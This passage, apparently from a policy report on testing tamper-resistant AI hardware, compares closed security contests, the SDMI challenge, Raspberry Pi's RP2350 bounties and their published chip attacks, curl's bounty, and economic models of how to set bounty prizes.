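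Microsoft (2022) argued that defences that depend on secrets, such as Morpheus, have not lasted because attackers find ways to leak the secrets. It preferred CHERI, which does not depend on secrets. Morpheus would rank first in FETT by fewest breaks, but the flaws reported in CHERI were mistakes in the surrounding software, which CHERI's developers could correct. If Microsoft is right, the weakness of Morpheus is in its basic idea.

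Academic comparisons have mostly concerned the original Morpheus. *Using Name Confusion to Enhance Security* (2019), which predates the contest, judged that changing keys every 50 milliseconds was enough against network attackers, but that its own faster-changing scheme would help against local attackers who can use side channels. *LIPPEN* (2026) rates Morpheus as stronger than ordinary address randomisation, but says that it needs considerable extra hardware and still does not fully protect pointers. Both papers proposed alternatives and compared designs on paper. Outsiders do not seem to have published a successful attack on either version of Morpheus.

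FETT could have produced more evidence about Morpheus at little extra cost. Its terms prevented the designers from talking to the entrants, so the designers could only guess which defences had stopped which attacks. Late in the contest, the organisers added a "high-value payout" (Austin, 2021, *Morpheus II*) for going from the database to running code on Morpheus, but nobody collected it. If they had also paid a small sum for usable logs of failed attempts, the logs would have shown whether the 535 entrants had tried many different ideas or repeated the same few.

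### Microsoft's and Intel's contests

Microsoft ran its Azure Sphere Security Research Challenge the same summer. Azure Sphere combines a chip, an operating system and a cloud service for internet-connected devices. Intel held *Guard-en Party* in spring 2022 as part of Project Circuit Breaker, its bug-bounty programme. The event covered SGX, an Intel technology for creating enclaves.

| | FETT | Azure Sphere | Guard-en Party |
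|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrants** | More than 580, from Synack's pool and a qualifying contest | 70, from more than 3,500 applications | 10, from 103 applications |
| **Length** | Three months | Three months | Eight days |
| **Support** | Cloud access, build tools, lists of attack scenarios | Development kits, office hours, a direct line to engineers | Training, hints, sessions with Intel engineers |
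| **Target** | Emulated prototypes | A product on sale | Two practice programs with planted flaws |
| **Result** | 10 valid flaws | 20 critical or important flaws | Two people chosen for a later campaign |

Microsoft received 40 reports, 30 of which led to improvements, according to its *Concluding the Azure Sphere Security Research Challenge* (2020). It paid $374,300 for 16 of them, an average of about $23,400 each. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out Over $374,000 for Azure Sphere Vulnerabilities* reported that awards ranged from $3,300 to $48,000. Researchers at the security company McAfee found one of the most serious attacks. It required physical access to the device and combined weaknesses in the device and the cloud service, including a previously unknown flaw in Linux. Microsoft sent a fix to all its customers in less than 30 days, and argued that the speed of repairs was as good a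 measure of the contest as the number of reports.

Nobody won either of the two $100,000 prizes in the Azure Sphere contest, which were for running code in Pluton, the chip's security processor, or in Secure World, its most protected software environment. This is weak evidence that either part is secure, because entrants had limited time to attack them. According to three entrants from Talos, Cisco's security research group (Bozzato, Lilith [-_-] and McDaniel, in *Cisco Talos reports 16 vulnerabilities in Microsoft Azure Sphere's sponsored research challenge*), studying those parts properly first required building an emulator or breaking through the outer layers of the system, and either task took a large share of the three months. Microsoft's monthly updates then closed the known ways through the outer layers, so entrants had to find new ones before they could go on.

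The Talos team thought that these updates, with about 70 people competing, rewarded quick work on easy targets and left the most critical parts "mostly unexamined". The team had hurried to report two very simple flaws before anyone else did. Another group had already reported one of them in an earlier exercise, but Microsoft had not fixed it in time. Part of Talos's most elaborate attack also overlapped with McAfee's. The number of entrants a contest should admit depends partly on how much duplication the sponsor will accept.

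The updates are part of how the product protects its customers, so Microsoft could justify them, but a real attacker can keep an old device offline and study it for a year. An organiser could give entrants a frozen version and still send fixes to customers. It could also supply some devices with the outer defences switched off, like the open samples that smartcard laboratories use. A $100,000 prize for the innermost part would then attract people who want to work on that part, and it would be more informative if they all failed.

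Intel's event had a more modest purpose, which was to rehearse for a larger contest on TDX, a newer Intel technology, and to find people for it. Intel's *Guard-en Party Summary* says 25 of the 103 applicants were qualified. Intel invited 14, and 10 took part. They attended training sessions and then looked for flaws that Intel had planted in two small programs. Intel chose two participants for the TDX campaign and put two more on a waiting list. The event provided no evidence about undiscovered flaws in SGX, but a sponsor could recruit for a confidential test in the same way.

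The organisers reported that they took so long to settle the scope that they nearly abandoned the event. They also wanted the practice programs ready two to six weeks earlier so that they could test them, and advised sending out agendas and reward tables at least a week ahead. Some entrants asked for more than a week to work on the exercises. These problems arose even though Intel had written the flaws itself. The organiser of a contest on a tamper-evident enclosure would also have to decide how many samples each entrant may destroy, which instruments are allowed, and what an inspector must fail to notice for an attack to count.

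None of these three contests shows that the format works for laboratory attacks on chips. FETT's entrants never touched the hardware, and Microsoft rewarded entrants for running code or changing software settings, not for reading a key out of silicon. A contest for laboratory attacks would have to either lend entrants a laboratory or select people who own the equipment, which would limit the field largely to the laboratories that already do certification.

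### People whom the screening excludes

Microsoft turned away about 98 percent of its applicants. Some were surely unsuitable, but an organiser that reads thousands of applications will tend to prefer people with a reputation or a well-known employer, who may well think alike. Such an organiser can miss people like the FETT newcomer. DARPA reduced the problem by letting people qualify through a test of skill, and a contest could reserve a share of its places for them. The test still favours people who are good at that kind of puzzle and have two weeks free, so someone who can quietly open and reseal an enclosure might do badly at it.

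Legal screening is harder to fix. Intel checked its entrants against sanctions and restricted-party lists, as American companies have to. For hardware meant to verify an AI agreement between rival states, these lists could exclude the experts whose governments most need convincing. The states would have to negotiate exemptions or run parallel contests in which each screens its own entrants.

### The SDMI challenge

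Confidentiality terms can do more damage than screening. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry standards group, offered the public $10,000 for breaking each of six technologies for controlling the copying of music. The contest was not vetted, but entrants had to accept a click-through agreement. Closed contests rely even more on such agreements.

Edward Felten of Princeton University formed a team with colleagues there and at Rice University. *Declaration of Dan Wallach* (Wallach, 2001), a sworn statement by one of the Rice members, explains that the team wanted to show that the whole class of technologies could never work. SDMI, by contrast, wanted to know which of the six to adopt. The team decided not to take the prize and planned to publish instead.

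Four of the technologies were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the music, and Felten's team announced in October that it had removed them. SDMI objected that the attacks spoiled the sound, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*. SDMI later acknowledged two successful attacks without saying who had made them. The Rice group gave up on a fifth technology because the website meant to check their attempts rejected everything, including SDMI's own valid files. The group ignored the sixth because the contest supplied much less information than a real attacker would have had.

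A scientific workshop accepted the team's paper. Two weeks before publication, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) who was also SDMI's secretary. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, pointed out that the agreement waived legal claims only for the duration and purposes of the contest. He wrote that publishing the results went beyond that and could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing copy protection. He also argued that one of the watermarks, made by the company Verance, was already in use on discs that nobody could recall, and that publication might help people remove it.

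Verance then asked for 25 changes to the paper. Wallach said the team believed they needed a deal with Verance to avoid a lawsuit, and that several of the changes would have made the paper scientifically inadequate. The team withdrew the paper in April 2001. The RIAA later told the court that it and SDMI had repeatedly said in public that they did not intend to sue (RIAA, 2001). Wallach, then an assistant professor, could not have paid for a defence if they had sued. He also put off writing a history of copy protection until the legal position was clear.

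The researchers sued in June to establish their right to publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Felten presented the paper at another conference in August, a few months late. A federal court dismissed the case in November, and the team decided not to appeal after being assured that the threats would not be repeated, according to EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*. A team with less support might have kept quiet, and the public would have heard only SDMI's version of the contest.

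### Terms that protect entrants and results

Defenders of closed contests can reply that SDMI wrote bad terms and that better ones are easy to write. The organiser should publish the rules before anyone signs, including what counts as a break and who decides. SDMI was judging attacks on technologies it hoped to adopt, so its complaint about sound quality was hard to trust. An outside judge would have helped, and so would testing the checking website before the contest opened.

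Entrants also need a right to publish after a fixed delay, which gives the sponsor a reason to fix flaws quickly. Talos published its Azure Sphere findings as Microsoft fixed them, but it was still withholding one unfixed finding when it wrote its account. If publication has to wait for a repair, a slow sponsor can suppress a result without threatening anyone.

That works well for software, but a flawed chip may stay in use for years, so Oppenheim's concern about discs already sold applies directly. As one compromise, entrants could publish the class of attack, its cost and the affected product on the fixed date, but withhold the working details until owners have had time to replace the hardware. Someone other than the maker should decide on any extension, because the maker can always find a reason for one.

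The last protection is safe harbour, a promise not to sue entrants who follow the rules. SDMI's waiver covered the attacks during the contest but not the paper about them. A useful promise would explicitly cover publication and analysis done after the closing date. It should also bind every company with rights in the device. Verance owned only one of the six technologies and was still able to demand 25 changes, and an AI server contains parts from many more suppliers. The organiser needs the suppliers' signatures before the contest starts, while they still expect their parts to withstand the attacks.

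## The case for open bounties

An open bounty removes the hardest part of running a closed contest, which is choosing the entrants. Anyone who can get the device may attack it, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will find the flaw. The sponsor pays only if someone succeeds. It also can't quietly pick testers who will go easy on the device, which is the main suspicion about red teams.

Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, offered such a bounty on its RP2350 chip in 2024. The case is unusually informative because a hired team, Hextree, also attacked the chip, and the sponsor and the attackers all published what they did.

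### The first RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor that companies build into other products, and it costs about $1.10. It keeps keys and security settings in one-time-programmable memory, which the owner can write to only once. Secure boot makes the chip run only software its owner has signed. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance in its power supply.

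Raspberry Pi launched the bounty at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. As the company explained in *Can you hack our new chip?*, entrants had to extract a 128-bit secret from the memory while these protections were on. The first to do so within 30 days would win $10,000, but nobody succeeded. Raspberry Pi then doubled the prize, extended the deadline to 31 December, and received four valid submissions. Under the official rules, it had to pay only one prize of $20,000, to a winner chosen by its judges. In January 2025 it announced in *Security through transparency* that it would pay all four in full, $80,000 in total.

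| Attacker | Class of attack | Equipment | Mitigation in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aedan Cullen** | Fault injection through the memory's power supply | Well under $1,000 | None |
| **Marius Muench** | Fault injection through the chip's power supply | Similar low-cost tools | Yes, a permanent setting that disables the abused feature |
| **Kévin Courdesses** | Laser fault injection | A home-built system for under €1,000 | None |
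| **IOActive** | Invasive imaging of the memory | An ion beam costing several hundred thousand dollars, or $400 to $600 an hour to rent | Partial, by storing secrets in a disguised form |
| **Hextree (commissioned, outside the contest)** | Electromagnetic fault injection | An electromagnetic pulse injector | Yes, but it prevents updates over USB |

Most of the prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), by a company that evaluates chips.

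The flaw Cullen found was in the circuit that reads the security settings when the chip starts. The circuit also reads a known value, and a wrong result indicates that the power has failed. But a memory that loses power can keep returning the last value read from it, so the circuit could receive the known value instead of the settings. When the circuit used that value as the settings, it happened to switch debugging back on, which made the secret easy to extract. The safeguard might have worked if the designers had chosen a different value.

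Muench got the chip to run unsigned code by making it skip one instruction. The designers had hardened the part of the program that accepts the relevant command, but the part that carries it out did not check what it received. Courdesses avoided the glitch detectors by grinding away some of the package and firing a laser at the back of the die.

The method developed by IOActive, a security company, shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is a 1, though the company thinks more work would let it read each bit separately. *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that developing the attack on test chips would take one to two weeks, and each target would then take one to two days. At Keysight's rental rates, one or two eight-hour days on the machine would cost between $3,200 and $9,600. Raspberry Pi paid the full prize for this incomplete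 result, though a sponsor that read its own rules strictly could have refused.

A sponsor shortlisting testers in summer 2024 might well have thought of IOActive, and perhaps of Muench, a researcher at the University of Birmingham. It would have had less reason to think of Cullen and Courdesses, who worked independently, but they found the two flaws for which Raspberry Pi had no mitigation.

Raspberry Pi, the sponsor, also got results it had not planned to ask for. A commenter on the launch report on the electronics site Hackaday, apparently writing for Raspberry Pi, said the rules excluded opening the package because the company wanted attacks that others could easily repeat. Two of the four winners opened the package. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimate of what a laser attack costs and became less confident in its glitch detectors.

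The prize was small for the work involved. Muench described a project that took several months and hit many dead ends, and one Hackaday reader compared entering to buying a lottery ticket. Money was not the only motive, since IOActive wrote that it had been looking for a project to demonstrate its invasive techniques. Raspberry Pi raised the prize and extended the deadline at the same time, so nobody can tell which change brought in the entries, but Muench's account suggests that one month was too short.

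A bounty on the enclosure of an AI server might not attract as much interest as the RP2350 bounty. Ten RP2350s cost only $11, so anyone can destroy several while testing attacks. The sponsor of an AI bounty would have to lend or give away expensive samples, and choosing who gets them would mean screening entrants again. Some attackers would also gain more by keeping their methods secret. A government that had learned to open its rival's enclosures would be unlikely to reveal the method for $20,000.

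### Hextree's work on the same chip

Raspberry Pi commissioned Hextree to evaluate secure boot, the glitch detectors and a coprocessor that double-checks sensitive operations. Hextree mostly used electromagnetic pulses, which disturb a small area of the chip without setting off the detectors. With two precisely timed faults, it could stop the chip from locking a page of its memory.

Hextree also assessed how well the defences worked. Even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible with some effort. The coprocessor inserts random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing, but Hextree found that a side channel reveals them. However, Hextree's assignment did not focus on the memory cells, where IOActive found the flaw with the widest consequences. The two formats differed in coverage at least partly because Raspberry Pi had asked for different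 things.

None of the five attacks duplicated another, which suggests that the chip had more flaws to find. Suppose it had *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and five groups each found one independently. The chance that all five would be different is:

*N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)(*N* − 3)(*N* − 4) / *N*⁵

If the chip had five flaws and each group found one at random, the chance that they would all find different ones is about 4 percent. The chance rises to 30 percent with ten flaws and 58 percent with twenty. The real chances are probably higher because the groups used different instruments, and someone with an ion beam will look in different places from someone with a voltage injector. Even so, it would have been rash to assume that the chip had only five flaws.

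The four-to-one count in the bounty's favor is also not a fair comparison with the red team. Thomas Roth of Hextree and Colin O'Flynn of NewAE, which makes testing tools, had worked on the chip's security before the launch. If their work led to any repairs, it left fewer easy flaws for the bounty hunters. Hextree then helped design the contest and built a circuit board that made the chip's power and clock easier to disturb, so the red team deserves some of the credit for the entrants' success.

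Hextree may also have had a head start of months. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reports that Raspberry Pi hired Hextree as an "off-field competitor" when it doubled the prize, to make sure of some useful results by January, but Hackaday had already reported a Hextree audit in August. Hextree was also one team with a set assignment, while an unknown number of people tried for the bounty and mostly left no record. A controlled comparison would need separate teams with the same scope, time and documents. Hiring Hextree was still a sensible precaution, because after a month without a claim Raspberry Pi couldn't know that four were coming.

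The winners and Roth later wrote a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which describes all five attacks and proposes defences. They faced none of the legal threats that followed the SDMI challenge.

### The repaired chip and the second challenge

In July 2025, about seven months after the challenge closed, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip called A4. The company explained in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* that it had repaired four of the five flaws by changing only some of the wiring layers. According to slides by Muench and colleagues, three of those repairs came in A3, an intermediate version. IOActive's attack on the memory still works on A4, and Raspberry Pi promised advice on storing secrets so that the attack reveals less.

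Raspberry Pi launched its second challenge with the new chip. This one concerned side channels in the company's AES software, which decrypts a product's program when the chip starts. To keep the key from leaking through the chip's power use, the software splits each piece *k* of it into four random-looking shares:

*k* = *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂ ⊕ *k*₃ ⊕ *k*₄

Here ⊕ means combining two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ. An attacker who learns any three shares still knows nothing about *k*, so they have to gather information about all four. The software also shuffled the order of its operations, which makes the measurements harder to line up.

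The prize was again $20,000, but this time only the first successful entrant would get it. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025) allowed every kind of side-channel attack but excluded fault injection and imaging of the memory. Entrants received the source code and could load keys they chose, much like a laboratory with open samples. A winning method also had to work on a normally locked chip, so that the extra help would not produce attacks that were useless in practice.

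The challenge was due to run for three months, but Raspberry Pi extended it to the end of 2025, then to 30 April 2026 and finally to 31 October 2026. Early in 2026, after nearly six months without a winner, it also made the target easier to attack by switching off the shuffling, as it explained in a blog post also called *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. It invited entrants to report partial leaks, and revealed that in its own tests it could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones but could not narrow down a real key. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced a winner. Removing a defence made the test more informative than another extension alone would have. However, one reader thought the prize was far too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

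Meanwhile, Ledger Donjon broke the repaired chip by a method that the second challenge excluded. Ledger Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), published that September, reports that the laboratory used a laser to restore debugging that the owner of an A4 chip had permanently disabled. The laboratory first located the right part of the circuit by the faint light it gives off. The attack required opening the chip's package and using about $250,000 of equipment.

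A sponsor that can't choose friendly testers can still set a scope that favors its product. Raspberry Pi had a good reason to keep its scope narrow, since it wanted to test new software, but its rules offered no reward for finding a new fault attack on A4. Ledger Donjon could look for one anyway because the chip was on sale and its documentation was public. It configured its chip as the first challenge had specified, so the challenge's setup was still useful as a standard test nearly two years after the contest closed.

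The equipment for the cheapest published method of extracting a complete secret cost less than $1,000 on the original chip and about $250,000 on A4, after the repairs. August (2026), in *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350*, found it rather impressive that a simple microcontroller took so much effort. The increase is probably the best evidence that the first bounty made the chip safer, but it overstates the gain. The laboratory used the equipment it had, and Courdesses's home-built laser suggests that a cheaper setup might work. Raspberry Pi was no longer offering a bounty for testing this.

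### Flaws that nobody can repair

When Raspberry Pi published the four winning attacks, a reader asked whether this publicised exploits. Eben Upton, the head of the company, agreed that it did, and added that the best policy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. But he wrote that it doesn't work to "put on a brave face" with customers when attackers already know about the flaw.

That is a good answer if attackers already know about the flaw. If only the bounty hunter knows, publication helps attackers who would otherwise have had to spend months finding it themselves. Keysight warned that both voltage attacks would suit a "modchip", an add-on circuit that typically costs less than $100. In ENISA's terms, the bounty paid for identification, and publication made the result available to everyone. Customers had no defence against Cullen's or Courdesses's attack from January until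 the new chips arrived in July. All the attacks required physical access, though, so the most exposed were companies that had put the same secret into many products.

The damage depends heavily on when the bounty runs. Raspberry Pi said it wanted to find weaknesses before companies widely used the chip in secure products. It ran its bounty in the month of launch, which is about as early as an open bounty can run if entrants have to buy the device. By the following July, the company had sold more than half a million boards carrying the chip. It withdrew its old chips from distributors when A4 came out, but one customer wrote that a reseller would offer A4 boards only once the old ones had sold out. A maker of AI hardware would need to start earlier, with pre-production samples, because replacing its devices would take years.

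Some of the devices at risk belong to companies that never agreed to a bounty. Raspberry Pi had bought its memory design from Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs. IOActive judged it highly likely that every product using the same memory family and manufacturing process has the same weakness. It saw little additional risk where each unit has its own key, because the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. If all the units share a key, reading one chip compromises the whole product line. Those manufacturers needed a warning, and a bounty's rules should specify who will contact them and how long they will have before publication.

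The sponsor can't fully control when an attack becomes public either. Cullen explained the attack at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference, before Raspberry Pi announced the results. Rules can require a delay, but if the delay is long and open-ended, researchers may prefer to skip the prize and publish.

### The burden of reading reports

Anyone may enter an open bounty, including people with nothing to report. In software, the best-known recent example is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019 the bounty had turned up 87 confirmed flaws and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. But the share of reports that described real flaws had fallen from somewhat over 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, so the team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more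 than twenty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, blamed AI-written text and people who exaggerated trivial findings to get paid.

curl may be an extreme case. The platform that hosted the bounty compared it with other open-source projects that pay rewards, including Ruby and Node, and their volume of reports had stayed flat or fallen slightly. What happened next is also hard to square with the idea that money was the whole problem. Reports dropped off at first, although the project had changed platforms at the same time. In March it returned to the old platform without any rewards, and a flood of good reports began. In *The pressure*, written in spring 2026, Stenberg said that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024 and were better than ever. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record twelve flaws. He was spending almost all his days on the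 reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

A hardware bounty can filter out most worthless reports by requiring a demonstration. A chatbot can write a plausible account of a flaw in seconds, but extracting a secret from a locked chip requires a working attack. Vumetric's *Raspberry Pi hands out prizes to all in the RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), a repost of a short news summary, says the prizes went to "all four entrants". If that is literally true, the judges had no bad entries to read. Raspberry Pi itself mentioned only the four valid entries.

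The demonstration has to be hard to fake. In the first RP2350 challenge, entrants wrote the secret into their own chips, so knowing it proved nothing and the judges had to assess the attack itself. A sponsor could instead send each entrant a locked chip containing a random 128-bit secret that only the sponsor knows. Checking a claim would then take seconds, and a guess would have a one in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) chance of being right.

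Incomplete attacks such as IOActive's could qualify in the same way. Suppose the sponsor fills 128 pairs of memory cells with random bits, and the entrant reports which pairs contain at least one 1. Each pair has a 3/4 chance of containing one, so the best guess without reading the cells is that every pair does. That guess is right with probability (3/4)¹²⁸, or about one in 10¹⁶.

None of this reduces the number of genuine entries. Pwn2Own requires a live demonstration, yet in Berlin AI tools helped to bring it more working exploits than it could schedule. The rewards are a strong incentive to enter. At the Irish event in October 2026, attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone alone earned $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Each entry there gets three ten-minute attempts, so 60 entries take at most 30 hours. An ion-beam attack takes a day or two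 per chip, so the same number of entries could occupy a laboratory for months if the judges had to watch.

Checking an attack by repeating it is also expensive. In *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*, Muench and colleagues warn that preparing chips for some of their attacks is irreversible and may destroy the chips. The judges would also need the same kind of instruments as the entrants.

If sponsors ask for less than a full demonstration, they again have to spend time reading submissions. In its second challenge, Raspberry Pi encouraged people to submit partial findings early and supplied an emulator for those without laboratory equipment. This probably draws in useful ideas, but a simulated leak is much easier to fake than a stolen key. An entry fee would discourage time-wasters, but Stenberg rejected one for curl because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would put off some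 people with real flaws to report. For expensive hardware, a refundable deposit on the sample might be easier to justify, since the sponsor has to protect its samples anyway.

Attacks on tamper-evident enclosures are the hardest to judge. The sponsor can seal a random number inside each box and ask the entrant to report it. A correct answer proves that the entrant got in, but not that an inspector would have missed the intrusion. To test that, the sponsor has to mix the returned boxes with untouched ones and give them all to inspectors who don't know which are which. Every serious entry therefore takes up inspectors' time, and an open bounty doesn't limit the number of entries.

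## Which format finds more flaws for the money

In all three formats, searching for flaws usually costs more than checking entries. The sponsor can pay for the search by the hour or by the result. In a simple model, the two ways of paying cost the same on average under several assumptions, so much of the disagreement about value for money is about whether those assumptions hold.

### A bounty that costs as much as ten red teams

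Suppose a device has one flaw and ten teams could look for it. Each would spend $30,000 and have a 10 percent chance of finding it, regardless of how the others do. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A sponsor that hires all ten at cost pays $300,000.

Now suppose the sponsor offers a prize *V* instead. If several teams find the flaw, the sponsor draws one of them at random and pays it the whole prize. The teams are equally good, so each can expect a tenth of whatever the sponsor pays out. With *n* teams, a cost *c* for each and a probability *p* that any one of them succeeds, entering is worthwhile only if:

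*V* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *n* ≥ *c*

Because the sponsor pays nothing when a bounty fails, the prize must be about $461,000 to attract all ten teams. The sponsor pays it only 65 percent of the time, so the expected payout is $300,000, exactly what it would have cost to hire the teams.

The flaw may also not exist. If everyone thinks it exists with probability *q*, the prize has to be 1/*q* times as large, or $921,000 if *q* is 50 percent and $4.6 million if *q* is 10 percent. The expected payout is still $300,000, but the sponsor must have the full prize available, which is a serious obstacle when the device is probably sound.

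The sponsor and the searchers may also disagree about *q*, and a bounty is a bargain for a sponsor that has good reason to think a flaw is less likely than the searchers do. For example, if the searchers think a flaw is 50 percent likely and the sponsor correctly thinks it is 10 percent likely, the $921,000 prize attracts all ten teams at an expected cost of $60,000.

### What breaks the tie

Risk aversion makes hiring cheaper. The sponsor has a 65 percent chance of paying one of ten equal teams, so each team has about a one-in-fifteen chance of winning the prize and otherwise loses $30,000. A researcher with $200,000 in savings who cares equally about each doubling of their wealth would want a prize of about $1.9 million before entering, which would raise the expected payout to $1.2 million. A large security company can spread the risk over many bounties and would enter for a much smaller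 prize. A sponsor that wants independent researchers to do expensive work should therefore consider paying some of their costs.

Bounties have an advantage when effort is hard to observe, because hunters who work half-heartedly waste their own money. A sponsor can count a red team's hours but can't easily tell how hard its members are thinking. If each hired team makes so little effort that its chance of success falls to 5 percent, the overall chance of finding a flaw drops from 65 to 40 percent, but the sponsor still pays $300,000. The records of failed attempts that Johnston and Garcia wanted from red teams would reduce this problem.

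People also look for flaws for publicity, practice or fun. If taking part is worth $20,000 to each team, the prize can fall to $154,000 and the expected payout to $100,000. These motives probably help explain how Raspberry Pi got four attacks on its RP2350 chip for $80,000. A sponsor loses much of this discount if it forbids entrants to publish, and a confidential red team is unlikely to offer the discount at all.

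Shared blind spots reduce the value of both formats. If all ten teams know the same techniques, they succeed or fail together, and $300,000 buys a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw.

### When the sponsor can't tell who is cheap

Costs vary from one searcher to the next, and the sponsor can't see most of the variation. One laboratory has an ion beam standing idle, while another would have to rent one by the hour. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, built this into an economic model of bug bounties and similar searches. The sponsor invites *n* people, who each know their own cost but only the general spread of everyone else's. Each person decides whether to search, and those whose cost is below some threshold *ĉ* do so. Someone exactly at the threshold breaks even:

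*ĉ* = *V* × (1 − (1 − *pF*)ⁿ) / (*nF*)

Here *F* is the probability that a person's cost is at most *ĉ*. If everyone enters, *F* is 1 and the right-hand side is the same as in the simpler model.

A single prize is the same for every entrant, so each receives the threshold cost on average, even if their own search cost much less. The effect on the sponsor depends on how many people it needs. Suppose ten people each have a 10 percent chance of success, and their costs are spread evenly between zero and $60,000. Their average cost is still $30,000.

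| Prize | Highest cost among those who enter | Expected entrants | Chance of a find | Expected payout | Cost of hiring as many people at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$168,000** | $15,000 | 2.5 | 22% | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| **$374,000** | $30,000 | 5 | 40% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| **$921,000** | $60,000 | 10 | 65% | $600,000 | $300,000 |

The small bounty costs half as much as hiring because it attracts only people whose search costs are low, while the large one costs twice as much as hiring because it pays everyone what the most expensive searcher requires. The last column assumes that hired people charge only what the work costs them, so real fees would be higher. Even so, a sponsor content with a modest chance of finding a flaw should prefer a small bounty, and one that needs nearly everybody to search should consider hiring them.

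Inviting more people can even reduce the chance that anyone finds a flaw, because each person then expects more competition and some stay out. In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, where most people have high costs, the chance falls from 31.1 percent with two people to 29.2 percent with four before rising again. The loss is small and occurs only when the flaw is fairly easy to find. A larger group always helps when each searcher's chance of success is low enough, which is the more likely situation for a good security chip.

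An open bounty may not find the flaw even if the number of entrants is unlimited. If searching costs each entrant at least $30,000, *p* is 10 percent and the prize is the same $461,000, the model predicts about nine entrants on average and a 60 percent chance of a find. This is slightly worse than ten committed teams, partly because the number of entrants varies. Doubling the prize raises the chance to about 95 percent but triples the expected payout, from $279,000 to $871,000. If some people would search for free, a large enough crowd would almost certainly find the flaw. Such people are common in software, but few of them have the equipment to test hardware, such as an ion beam.

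Gersbach and colleagues also worked out the best prize for a very large crowd. If finding the flaw is worth *W* to the sponsor and *c* is the lowest cost at which anyone can search, the best prize is:

*V* = *W* × *c* × ln(*Wp*/*c*) / (*Wp* − *c*)

With the same *p* and *c*, a sponsor that would gain $10 million from learning of the flaw should offer about $1.1 million. If it would gain $100 million, the best prize is only about $1.7 million, because a $1 million prize already attracts enough people that one of them will very likely find the flaw. These figures assume that the flaw exists, so a sponsor that doubts it would have to offer more.

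### Adding a paid expert or more prizes

In the model, hiring a mediocre expert alongside a bounty can lower the chance of finding a flaw. The expert always searches and competes for the same prize, which discourages some of the crowd from searching. In the example with mostly high costs, two invited people have a 31.1 percent chance of finding the flaw. Adding an expert with an 11 percent chance of success lowers the total to 29.2 percent.

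The expert does harm only by reducing what the others can win. A sponsor can avoid this by paying the red team separately and promising the bounty's winner the full prize whatever the red team finds. The sponsor must also pay the bounty for flaws the red team has already reported, so it will sometimes pay twice for the same discovery.

Splitting the budget into several prizes makes it less likely that anyone will find a flaw, because fewer people enter than for a single prize of the same total. The split can still be good value, since the sponsor pays the second prize only if a second person succeeds. In an example with two possible searchers, the sponsor does better with prizes of three-quarters and one-quarter of the budget than with one prize of the full amount. If the sponsor can also choose the total, it can do just as well with a single, smaller prize.

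That result applies to a search for one flaw, but a chip may have many. If a sponsor pays only the first winner, everyone else has a reason to stop looking or to sell their flaw to someone else. The payments for the RP2350 went to four people with four different attacks. A sponsor that wants to find several flaws should offer a prize for each distinct one.

### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

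A bounty on a device that is probably sound needs a very large prize to attract searchers. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests planting a flaw and paying for its discovery too, so that searchers have something to find even if the device has no real flaws. One planted flaw is enough, because its only purpose in the model is to attract searchers, and a flaw that is easy to find does that most cheaply. In an example with two searchers and a tight budget, planting a flaw raises the sponsor's expected net benefit by about a quarter. The advantage disappears once the budget reaches nearly half of what finding the real flaw is worth to the sponsor.

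In the ten-team example, with a 10 percent chance that a real flaw exists, the sponsor could replace the $4.6 million prize with $300,000 for a planted flaw that every team will find. Each team would then get its $30,000 back on average. But the sponsor would be certain to pay, so it would in effect be hiring ten self-selected teams. The teams could also report the planted flaw and stop searching, which the model rules out by assuming that every entrant searches for every flaw. A real sponsor would have to hide the planted flaw behind the parts it most wants people to examine.

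The sponsor also has to prove that it planted the flaw, especially if nobody finds it. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the contest, a sealed record of the flaw that it can open later but can't alter. Planted flaws would also help the sponsor decide which reports to read first. Gersbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than a quarter of submissions to major bounty platforms were valid, and they propose starting with reports from people who have also found the planted flaw. Planting a flaw is easier in firmware than in silicon, where the sponsor would have to manufacture a special batch of chips.

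### How many contestants to admit

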